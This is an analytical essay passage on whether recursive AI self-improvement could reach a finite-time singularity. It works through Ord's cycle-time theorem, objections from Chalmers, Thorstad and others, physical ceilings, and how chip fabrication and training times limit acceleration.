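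If the true law were a power of A with a randomly chosen exponent, the chance of real progress falling between the exponential and the blow-up would be zero. Ord replies that the power law is an assumption and that A log A can arise naturally when its two factors have different sources. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, with each one's contribution growing as the log of their number because they learn a little from each other. But he concedes that the zone is narrow. If ideas become harder to find, or researchers duplicate each other's work, the law could easily fall outside it. He would consider this argument something of a footnote if it were the whole case for acceleration without a date.

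### A design cycle of fixed length

In the equations so far, every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord's main argument is that real feedback takes time. A new AI system needs training before it can help build its successor, and a new chip needs a factory. He compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. These steps are usually too short for people to notice, and a smooth equation describes the noise well enough, but in AI research the steps can last months or years.

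Suppose each cycle takes one year and adds the square of the current level:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + A(n)²

The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The smooth version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², has the solution A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

The stepped version grows as a double exponential, with the number of digits in A roughly doubling each year. A stronger feedback rule speeds up growth, but A remains finite at every date, because only finitely many cycles fit before then and each adds a finite amount. If each cycle adds e^A, for example, A grows as a tower of exponentials that gains a level with every cycle. A also remains finite if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, because it can't grow faster than it would if every cycle took the minimum time.

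So a fixed cycle time allows many more feedback rules to produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. In the smooth equations, only rules barely stronger than proportional do this, while with a fixed cycle every rule for which f(A)/A grows without limit does.

Growth doesn't have to come in steps to avoid a blow-up. Ord also considers a smooth equation in which the growth rate of A depends on the level of A a fixed time T earlier. Over any period of length T, the growth rate depends only on values of A from the previous period, which are finite, so A rises by a finite amount. Repeating the argument for each period shows that A stays finite at every date.

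*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up that cites Ord, confirms this for a model of AI research. Without a delay, the model blows up when the returns to research, r, are above 1, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A fixed delay before improvements take effect removes the blow-up, however short the delay. Growth then approaches a double exponential, in which log A is multiplied by roughly r during each delay. With the paper's illustrative value of r = 1.386 and a six-month delay, the number of digits in A would eventually double about every 13 months.

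### Ord's theorem

A fixed cycle is a special case. In the halving series from Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, each cycle is shorter than the last, and Ord asks exactly how quickly cycles have to shrink. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth cycle takes, and let the nth improvement be the amount it adds to A. His theorem is that A blows up at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- the cycle times have a finite sum;
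- the improvements have an unbounded sum.

He calls the requirement on cycle times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time. The requirement on improvements is the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are necessary. If the cycle times have no finite sum, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite sum, A can never rise above its starting level plus that sum. The two conditions together are also sufficient. Suppose both hold, and let t∞ be the sum of the cycle times. For any level, some finite number of cycles carries A past it, and those cycles finish before t∞. So A passes every finite level before t∞, which is what a blow-up means.

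Cycle times can shrink to zero and still fail the test. Compare cycles that take 2/n years with cycles that take 2/n² years:

| Cycles completed | Years, if the nth takes 2/n | Years, if the nth takes 2/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.86 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 14.97 | 3.288 |
| 1,000,000 | 28.8 | 3.290 |
| infinitely many | no limit | 3.290 |

If the nth design cycle takes 2/n years, the first million cycles take about 29 years, the first billion take about 43, and the total grows without limit. If the nth cycle takes 2/n² years, infinitely many cycles take about 3.3 years in total.

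These series also explain Moravec's 1999 finding that V = W gives an exponential and V = W² gives a finite date. Suppose that designing each generation of machines takes two years by the machines' own clock. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, its cycle takes 2/n calendar years, and speed grows exponentially in calendar time. If it is n² times as fast, its cycle takes 2/n² years, and speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

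Small improvements are enough. A can grow by 1 in each cycle, or by only 1/n in the nth cycle, because those amounts also have no finite sum. Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two examples. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four cycles, which take just over two units of time, but it never blows up. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds 1/n to A. After four cycles and about the same amount of time, A has gained just over 2, but it blows up after about 100.6 units.

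The example also shows that the theorem can mislead, even though it correctly separates processes that eventually become infinite from those that never do. Over the first hundred units, a process that never becomes infinite can be ahead of one that does, and people living through that period would care more about which is ahead.

The theorem does not refute the halving series either. Ord agrees that Solomonoff's argument holds in stepped form, but he thinks it highly unlikely that any real cycle could keep shrinking towards zero.

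Progress in separate steps can still blow up at a finite date, as long as nothing keeps the steps from getting shorter. In the version of Li and colleagues' model without a delay, improvements arrive one at a time, at random intervals that tend to shorten as ability rises. Suppose each improvement doubles ability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. With their illustrative exponent of 1.39, each later wait is on average 24% shorter than the one before, and the average time to the blow-up is 19 months. Li and colleagues also prove that, whatever the pattern of improvement sizes, the process is certain to blow up when r is above 1 and never does when r is 1 or less.

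### Why a shrinking doubling time doesn't suffice

Outside the halving series, cycle time and doubling time can differ widely. In Ord's formula, the doubling time during a cycle is the length of the cycle divided by the number of doublings that happen in it:

Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

So the doubling time can shrink because cycles get shorter or because each cycle achieves more. The rule A(n + 1) = A(n) + A(n)² shows what happens when cycles stay at one year and achieve more:

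| Year | A at the start | Doublings during the year | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 42 | 5.4 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 1,806 | 10.8 | 1.1 months |

By the end of the table, the doubling time is halving once a year, while the number of doublings in each year keeps rising. In the 2, 1, ½ series, the doubling time halves with every doubling, which is why the times add up to a finite total. Here each year's doublings still take a year in total, so the total time grows without limit as the table continues and never converges on a finite date.

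Ord concludes that only the cycle time can set the threshold for a blow-up. Strictly speaking, a blow-up also follows if the times of all successive doublings add up to a finite total, but checking this requires knowing every future doubling. A record of the doubling time falling from 12 months to one is consistent with either outcome, whereas knowing that no cycle can take less than a month would rule out a blow-up.

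He gives an example of how rising growth rates can be misread. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months. If the pattern continues, ability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This eventually outgrows every exponential but not a double exponential, and it is finite at all times. Someone who assumed the power-law equation would instead infer hyperbolic growth from the rising rates, and therefore a date at which ability becomes infinite.

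"Doubling time" is also ambiguous, even when everyone agrees on the growth law. Li and colleagues distinguish three meanings. With their exponent of 1.39, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, because growth speeds up, and the blow-up comes after 16.7 months. Unless a forecast specifies which doubling time it uses, its date is uncertain by more than two months.

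### What the position concedes

Growth without a date can still be extremely fast. If the squaring rule runs on a shorter cycle of a tenth of a year, and each cycle adds a tenth of A², then A is only 6.1 after one year, when the smooth equation is infinite. After two years, A has 104 digits. People would still have little time to adjust, and Ord doesn't present the lack of a singularity as reassuring. He points out that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve kept its old shape, each year would bring a decade of progress.

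Ord also concedes that his classification depends on what happens as the number of cycles goes to infinity, and no real process gets that far. He hopes the division between growth with and without a date will remain useful in the real world, but says this isn't guaranteed. Measurements over a limited range can't settle whether growth has a date, because feedback could follow A² over the whole observed range and become merely proportional to A above it, or the reverse. Ord therefore treats evidence of increasing returns as a limited sign that an explosion is under way, and wants AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for training new models.

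This is a better use of the theorem than treating it as a forecast. The argument against a finite date is strong because it assumes only that one stage of the cycle has a minimum length. But it doesn't estimate that length, and the practical outcome depends heavily on whether the minimum is a year or an hour.

Ord is more cautious than the mathematics requires. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him on 2 July, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. In the paper, Ord expects that even a successful explosion would pass from accelerating growth to fast but steady exponential growth, then flatten as ability approached some upper limit.

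## The case that improvement levels off

Other writers expect improvement to level off much sooner than Ord does, or see no good reason to think it won't. Their arguments are largely independent, so a reply to one can fail to answer the others.

### Endless gains with a finite total

In a 2012 symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument for a series of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers quotes him as saying that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit".

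Chalmers himself had given a numerical example of this possibility, in which the first successor is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every system surpasses the one before it, but the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches 1.214, so none is 22% more intelligent than the first designer. Ord's boundlessness condition therefore fails. If each generation were also twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, but intelligence would still rise by only 21%. In a passage quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh likewise says that an AI system might improve itself infinitely often while the overall change in its intelligence stayed bounded.

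Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked his definitions. A system belongs to the series only if it exceeds its designer by at least a fixed amount δ, the gap between the first superhuman AI and its creator. A series of shrinking gains therefore stops counting once the gains fall below δ. The original article also allows δ to be a ratio, which makes every gain proportional. The rules below all begin with a gain of 10%, from a starting level of 1:

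| Gain per generation | Level after 10 | Level after 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous percentage | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10% divided by n in the nth generation | 1.33 | 1.56 | none |
| A fixed amount of 0.1 | 2 | 6 | none |
| A fixed 10% | 2.59 | 117 | none |

This answers the formal objection, but a definition can't ensure that the next system in the series will exist. Chalmers accepts this. His argument requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He wrote in 2012 that the success of his case may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also had no knockdown argument that AI far beyond human level is possible.

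Growth under the second rule in the table has no limit, but a hundredfold gain would take about 6 × 10^19 generations, which is a plateau for practical purposes. With a fixed 10% gain per generation, it takes 49. Chalmers suggests restricting the thesis to a limited run of steps, perhaps 100. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether gains hold up for some dozens of generations, and much less about what happens after infinitely many.

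Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone who is better at teaching than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers thinks a defender of Good's argument could argue that AI design is different, but he doesn't supply the argument.

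McDermott also objected that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument uses an extendible method only once, to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, and that later systems would find new methods. He added that even if intelligence were near its limit, speed and numbers could still greatly increase what AI achieves. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. A team of the same size and talent would have to think about 160 million times faster to do this, which is 27 doublings of speed. The reply is good if more hours of the same kind of thought can solve hard problems, but Vinge used his example of the dog to question that.

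### How a ceiling changes the curve

The standard equation for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic,

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

where g is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. Sandberg suggests one way it could apply to knowledge. If the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and finding them gets harder. While A is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The amount added per year peaks when A reaches half of K, and growth then slows to nothing.

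Suppose an exponential curve starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and a logistic curve starts at the same value and growth rate but has a ceiling of 1,000. After ten years the logistic curve reaches 31 and the exponential 32. After twenty years they reach 506 and 1,024, and after thirty, 970 and 32,768. During the first decade, the ceiling would be hard to detect even with fairly good data.

The logistic's doubling time lengthens from the very beginning, though, if only slightly. Evidence of shrinking doubling times would therefore count against a plain logistic, the kind of curve that Modis fitted to history. It wouldn't count against a ceiling. Putting the same bracket into the equation for the halving series gives

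dA/dt = (A²/4)(1 − A/K)

This can be integrated exactly, and with A = 1 at the start the time needed to reach a level A is

t = 4[1 − 1/A + (1/K) ln(A(K − 1)/(K − A))]

| Level A | Years with no ceiling | Years with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 2.003 |
| 10 | 3.600 | 3.609 |
| 100 | 3.960 | 3.979 |
| 500 | 3.992 | 4.020 |
| 900 | 3.996 | 4.032 |
| 990 | 3.996 | 4.042 |

Near the end, A takes 13 days to double from 62.5 to 125, 7 days to reach 250, and four and a half days to reach 500. It then never doubles again. Someone who measured A only up to 500 would see its doubling time still shrinking.

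The usual reply to the argument from ceilings is that a distant ceiling ends an acceleration without preventing it. This is correct, but a nearby ceiling leaves little room to accelerate. With a ceiling of 1,000, the growth rate in this model climbs from 25% a year to a peak equivalent to 6,250% a year. With a ceiling of 3, it rises only from 17% to 19% before declining, which is too small an increase to call an explosion.

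### Where the ceiling might be

Physics sets limits on anything that uses matter and energy. Sandberg points out that nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that expands for a time t can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. In the long run, its resources can grow no faster than t³. A quantity that grows as t³ doubles when the elapsed time increases by 26%, so a doubling takes 26 years after a century and 260 years after a millennium. If a civilisation started with a volume the size of the Earth and doubled it every two years, then after about 230 years it would need more space than light could have reached.

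Another limit, the Bekenstein bound, says that a system of radius R and total energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram within a radius of one metre, this is on the order of 10^43 bits. Sandberg calls such limits very wide, since at most they rule out infinite storage. A one-kilogram device that holds 10^13 bits, a little over a terabyte, could double its capacity about a hundred times before reaching the bound. At two years per doubling, that would take about two centuries.

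These bounds apply to storage and volume, and the ceiling on intelligence could be far lower. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a fundamental upper bound on intelligence among Walsh's objections. It responds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an AI could think up to a million times faster than a person, but the quality of its thought could still be bounded. Chalmers argues more directly that evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. McDermott agrees up to a point, saying it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible.

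This makes a ceiling just above human level unlikely. But it doesn't show that the ceiling is a thousand times higher, and the reply about distant ceilings depends on a ceiling roughly that high.

People can also raise particular ceilings by inventing ways around them. Sandberg reviews a model of cities in which output rises faster than population, with an exponent β above 1, while the cost of upkeep rises only in proportion:

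dX/dt = aX^β − bX

Here X is the city's size, and a and b are constants. With enough resources, a city that starts large enough to cover its upkeep reaches infinite size at a finite date. The model's creators expect a shortage to come first, after which the city shrinks unless an innovation removes the constraint. Each innovation restarts the growth, but the next crisis comes sooner, after an interval proportional to 1/X^(β − 1), where X is the size at the restart. The innovations needed to sustain growth therefore come closer and closer together, and the intervals between them add up to a finite time, so the sequence again ends at a finite date. A sceptic can accept that innovation could remove each constraint and still doubt that innovations could keep coming this quickly.

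### Does an infinity refute the model?

The growth theorists Hakenes and Irmen, who allowed only p = 1, ruled out a blow-up without asking where a ceiling might be. They took from the economist Robert Solow the principle that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time.

Their other condition, that knowledge can't have started from zero at any past date, shows why the principle is a poor test. Suppose knowledge now grows at 2% a year. With p = 1.5, the formula t∗ = 1/((p − 1)g) puts infinite knowledge 100 years in the future. With p = 0.5, it gives −100, which means knowledge was zero a century ago. Since it wasn't, the equation with p = 0.5 can't describe the whole of the past century, but p could still be 0.5 today. Likewise, if infinite knowledge is impossible, that shows only that the equation with p = 1.5 can't hold for the whole of the next century.

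Sandberg also observes that economists usually seem to avoid explosive growth in their published models by choosing equations that exclude it. If so, the rarity of explosive growth in those models is weak evidence against it, because the rarity partly reflects the choice of equations.

Sornette and Johansen propose in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that a singularity foreshadows a change of regime. In the passage Sandberg quotes, they call the change fundamental and abrupt, like a phase transition. Sandberg takes the more modest view that a singularity probably marks either a transition to another kind of growth or a point near which factors missing from the model become important.

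World population fits the modest view better. A well-known model from 1960 had it reaching infinity in 2026. Sandberg notes that population has departed from the model's hyperbola since 1970, more than fifty years before that date, and forecasters now expect it to flatten gradually. A model can therefore reach infinity even when the acceleration it describes is real, but the date of the infinity doesn't show when the acceleration will stop.

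### Thorstad and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes how fast and for how long machine intelligence would grow once it approached the human level. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach that level, and he doesn't claim to know where the limit of machine intelligence is.

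He divides the hypothesis into three claims: that the general intelligence of self-improving AI is a quantity, that it grows at an accelerating rate, and that this continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's fate. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most advocates therefore assume faster growth. One model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has intelligence growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaching infinity at 18 months.

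Thorstad regards such growth as improbable in advance, so it needs strong evidence, and a record of rapid growth so far is not enough. He then gives reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- One slow stage can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
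- Chipmakers face limits on heat and capital, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computation have brought at best linear gains in performance.

The last point seems the most original. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what "intelligent" means here, and why more intelligence in that sense should make computers proportionately better at designing AI.

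He then argues that the leading defences don't meet that burden. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing could help create the computer, while someone with fairly little less design ability would have created nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the comparison conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Both criticisms are fair, but Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis and had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

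Bostrom sets the rate at which intelligence improves equal to the design effort that goes into it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that one unit of improvement requires. Suppose that human effort stays roughly constant while the system's capacity A doubles every 18 months. Recalcitrance must then be falling in proportion to 1/A. Once the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = A/(1/A) = A². This is equivalent to Yudkowsky's subjective clock, which also gives an exponent of 2.

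Thorstad (2022), in the working-paper version of his article, objects to both historical premises. He argues that more transistors don't mean proportionately more intelligence, and that human effort wasn't constant. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Either objection alone leaves the growth faster than exponential. Let A stand for computing power. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplies it about three million times, so an eighteen-fold rise in effort means that effort grew roughly as A^0.19. This lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.81. Alternatively, suppose that machines' research effort grows only with the logarithm of computing power, a strong version of Thorstad's point about performance. The growth law is then Kurzweil's A log A. Only the combination produces a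 slowdown:

| Correction to Bostrom's model | dA/dt proportional to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A² | finite date |
| Past human effort rose eighteen-fold | A^1.81 | finite date |
| Machine effort grows only as log A | A log A | accelerates without a date |
| Both | A^0.81 log A | eventually slower than exponential |

The calculation assumes that difficulty keeps rising with computing power as it did before 2014. If it does, Thorstad's reasons are much stronger together than separately. But this result depends heavily on the logarithm, which a defender of the singularity argument can challenge.

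Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. On the standard Elo scale, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale. He offers this as a quibble against the singularity, but it applies equally to Thorstad's claim that the gains have been merely linear. The feedback loop depends on how much faster research goes when computing power doubles, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

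The requirement for sustained growth is also smaller than it sounds. One pair of advocates Thorstad cites asks for intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, which is seven to ten doublings. Hyperbolic growth could achieve this, but so could steady doubling every two years, which would take 13 to 20 years. The burden of proof Thorstad describes is heaviest for the claim of a finite-time singularity. Someone who claims only ten more doublings needs much less evidence, but still has to show that each doubling won't be far harder to achieve than the last.

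## How short can a design cycle become?

The halving series requires every part of a design cycle to keep shrinking, but thinking is only one part. Engineers also wait for a factory to make chips, a computing cluster to train a model, an experiment to run, or testers to check a product before someone approves it. Faster thinking shortens the design work directly, but it shortens these waits only if someone finds a quicker way to do those steps.

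### A cycle with five fixed weeks

Suppose again that each cycle doubles computing speed and that the first takes two years. This time, 0.1 years of every cycle (about five weeks, or 5% of the first cycle) stays fixed however fast the researchers think. The other 1.9 years of the first cycle are thinking time, which halves with each cycle.

| Cycle | Thinking (years) | Fixed steps (years) | Finished at year | Speed afterwards |
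|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 3.05 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 3.96 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 4.34 | 64 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.1 | 4.59 | 256 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 5.00 | 4,096 |

In the pure series, speed becomes infinite at year 4. In the series with waiting time, it has doubled four times by then and never becomes infinite, though it still grows extremely fast. By the twelfth cycle, thinking takes eight hours and waiting takes up nearly all of the cycle, so speed doubles about every five weeks. It passes 4,000 times its starting level by year 5 and 4 million times by year 6.

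The length of the fixed steps matters more than their existence. If they take f years per cycle, the first n cycles take fn + (4 − 2f)(1 − 2^(−n)) years in total. For all but small n, that is about f(n − 2) years longer than the series without fixed steps.

| Fixed time per cycle | Doublings by year 5 | Years to 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 22 | 2 times |
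| 3 months | 6 | 8.5 | 16 times |
| 0.1 years | 12 | 5.8 | 1,024 times |
| 1 week | 54 | 4.3 | about 10^16 times |
| None | no limit | 4.0 | infinite at year 4 |

If the ceiling is about a million times above today's level, adding a fixed week to each design cycle would therefore make little practical difference, whereas adding a fixed year would make the climb take two decades.

It also matters whether the steps are fixed or only slow to improve. If the five weeks shrank by 10% with every cycle, they would add up to one year over infinitely many cycles, and the blow-up would return at year 4.8. Showing that factories improve more slowly than chips is therefore not enough to rule out a finite date. By Ord's theorem, a finite date is ruled out only if the cycle times add up to infinity, and the simplest way for that to happen is for some step to have a minimum length.

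### How the wait looks from inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagined a society of minds that run as software. If extra computing power speeds up these minds and their virtual surroundings equally, they notice no change in their own world. But if they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down. If their speed grows hyperbolically, they experience an endless future by their own clock within a finite calendar time, and the outside world eventually appears to stop.

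People outside could record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind, and eventually their recording equipment could no longer keep up. Hutter suspects that neither group would recognise an intelligence explosion, since insiders would feel no acceleration and outsiders couldn't follow events inside.

He also notes that the insiders' hardware has to come from factories in the outside world. He expects the insiders to design better machines for those factories, at an accelerating pace. But unless the factories speed up as much as the insiders do, physical steps will come to account for most of the insiders' wait. In the example with five fixed weeks, the researchers spend 1.9 years of the first cycle thinking and 0.1 years waiting. In the twelfth cycle, they run at 2,048 times their original speed. By their own clock, they still think for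 1.9 years, but they wait for 205 years. To researchers running at a thousand times human speed, a week's review by a human safety team would feel like 19 years.

They could spend those two centuries examining their last results more thoroughly and planning the next design better, so that each cycle brought more than a doubling. Hutter thinks that more reflection per observation should improve decisions, but that there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. If the gains per cycle kept growing, progress would continue to accelerate even at a fixed cycle time, as with Ord's squaring rule.

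Extra computing power can also run more minds instead of faster ones, as in Solomonoff's model. Hutter argues that a larger society can produce more inventions per calendar year even if no individual speeds up. It can send more designs to the factory at once, but it still has to wait for the first one to be manufactured.

### Making a chip

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a recent case in which AI helped with the design. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had taken nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time for a custom chip at one and a half to two years, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years for a high-performance chip on a leading-edge process.

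In a later report, *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits its models with shortening the loops of design, measurement and verification. It's hard to say how much time the models saved. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's partner Broadcom also saves time by reusing its own logic from one custom chip to the next. The length of the cycle also depends on where the count starts. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months to tape-out because they start from the hiring of the team.

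The rest of the timeline is mostly physical:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI starts to hire the design team | mid-2024 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| Engineers begin work on actual chips | about May 2026 |
| Planned first deployment | end of 2026 |
| Most of the currently scheduled output | end of 2027 |

First deployment is due about 13 months after tape-out, which is longer than the nine months of design. If AI had reduced the design time to zero, the path to first deployment would have taken 13 months instead of 22, a speed-up of 1.7 times. The path to the end of 2027 would have taken 25 months instead of 34, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Fixing mistakes and making improvements require further passes through the factory. Shan and colleagues report that a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was already in fabrication in August 2026.

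Installation is also slow. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install racks for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025).

These figures are not physical minimums, because a production schedule also depends on a company's factory capacity and money, and a more urgent project might move faster. But by these figures, the stage that AI has helped to shorten was already less than half of the cycle.

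It takes longer to develop a better chip factory than a better chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for many leading designers, says it started high-volume production with its 3-nanometre process in 2022 and volume production with its 2-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. It announced a successor called A14 in 2025 and plans to start production in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

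Much also remains to be done after a technology works in the laboratory. About two and a half years before A14's expected mass production, nearly 90% of its test memory chips already worked. According to Tom's Hardware, this could let TSMC start early if customers have designs ready, but a highly repetitive test chip doesn't show how well a commercial processor will turn out. TSMC's long-term transistor research looks 8 to 10 years ahead, and Ord allows decades for a successor to EUV lithography, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

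### Training a model

Improving software doesn't require a new factory, so a feedback loop that improves only software could run much faster. Its longest physical step is usually training. In early 2025, Tom Davidson estimated that training a leading AI system took about three months and that successive frontier models were one to two years apart.

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 for 38 frontier language models, and by 1.2 a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds. Longer runs account for about a third of the increase in training computation since 2018. Developers chose them to get more computation from the same chips, so the trend doesn't show that training is hard to shorten.

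There is also an economic reason to limit training time, because a run that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Suppose technology improves at a continuous rate g and the model has to be ready by a fixed deadline. A run of length L starts with technology e^(−gL) times as good as what is available at the deadline, so its useful computation is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months, which is also Epoch's median estimate. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

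The formula bears on the halving argument because the best training time falls in proportion as progress speeds up. If technology improved ten times as fast, the best length would be 26 days, and developers would have a reason to shorten their runs even if nothing forced them to. However, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested an earlier version of this reasoning against past runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the upper bounds the reasoning gave, but the data didn't support its underlying model of how researchers behave. The 26-day figure is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, though it indicates the incentive to shorten runs.

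Other software improvements need no new base model. Developers can train a model further after its long initial run, which is called post-training, or rewrite its scaffold, the program that supplies it with tools and instructions. Ord estimates that a loop of redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, while a loop of improving pretraining takes months. Work on the Jalapeño chip's software falls in between. Shan and colleagues report that engineers more than doubled the chip's output at some settings in less than two weeks.

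Short loops can't sustain an explosion by themselves if they run out of improvements. Ord gives the example of a fixed model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold. It might find some gains, but he thinks it very unlikely that this alone would lead to an explosion. An explosion would then depend on the slower cycle of producing a better model, or eventually a better chip.

### Would retraining stop the acceleration?

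In a 2025 note for the research organisation Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that the stock of chips stays the same. He concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

In his simplest argument, he estimates that without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the standard growth equation, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(p − 1), so five doublings correspond to a feedback exponent p of 1.2, compared with 2 for the halving series.

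With retraining, doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the training time. Developers can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, which takes half as long if the chips can share the work well enough. The pace now doubles after six doublings instead of five, and p falls to 1.17. The time to the blow-up, 1/((p − 1)g), therefore rises from 5/g to 6/g, which gives Davidson's figure of 20%. In his most aggressive case, the number of doublings needed rises from one to two, so the acceleration takes twice as long.

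This argument still gives a finite date only because it assumes that training time can halve forever. Cutting a three-month run to about an hour takes 11 halvings, and each uses up a doubling of efficiency that could have made the AI more capable. Davidson expects real progress to hit some other limit before the mathematical model reaches infinity, and he doesn't suggest that the halving could continue forever.

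He also built a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training a leading model still takes 100 days. Half of the computing power then goes to research on algorithms and half to continuous retraining. These are the months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model:

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Initial run of 100 days | Initial run of 30 days |
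|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long with the 100-day training run and about twice as long with the 30-day run. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take three months when automation arrives, and much more plausible if they take a month or less.

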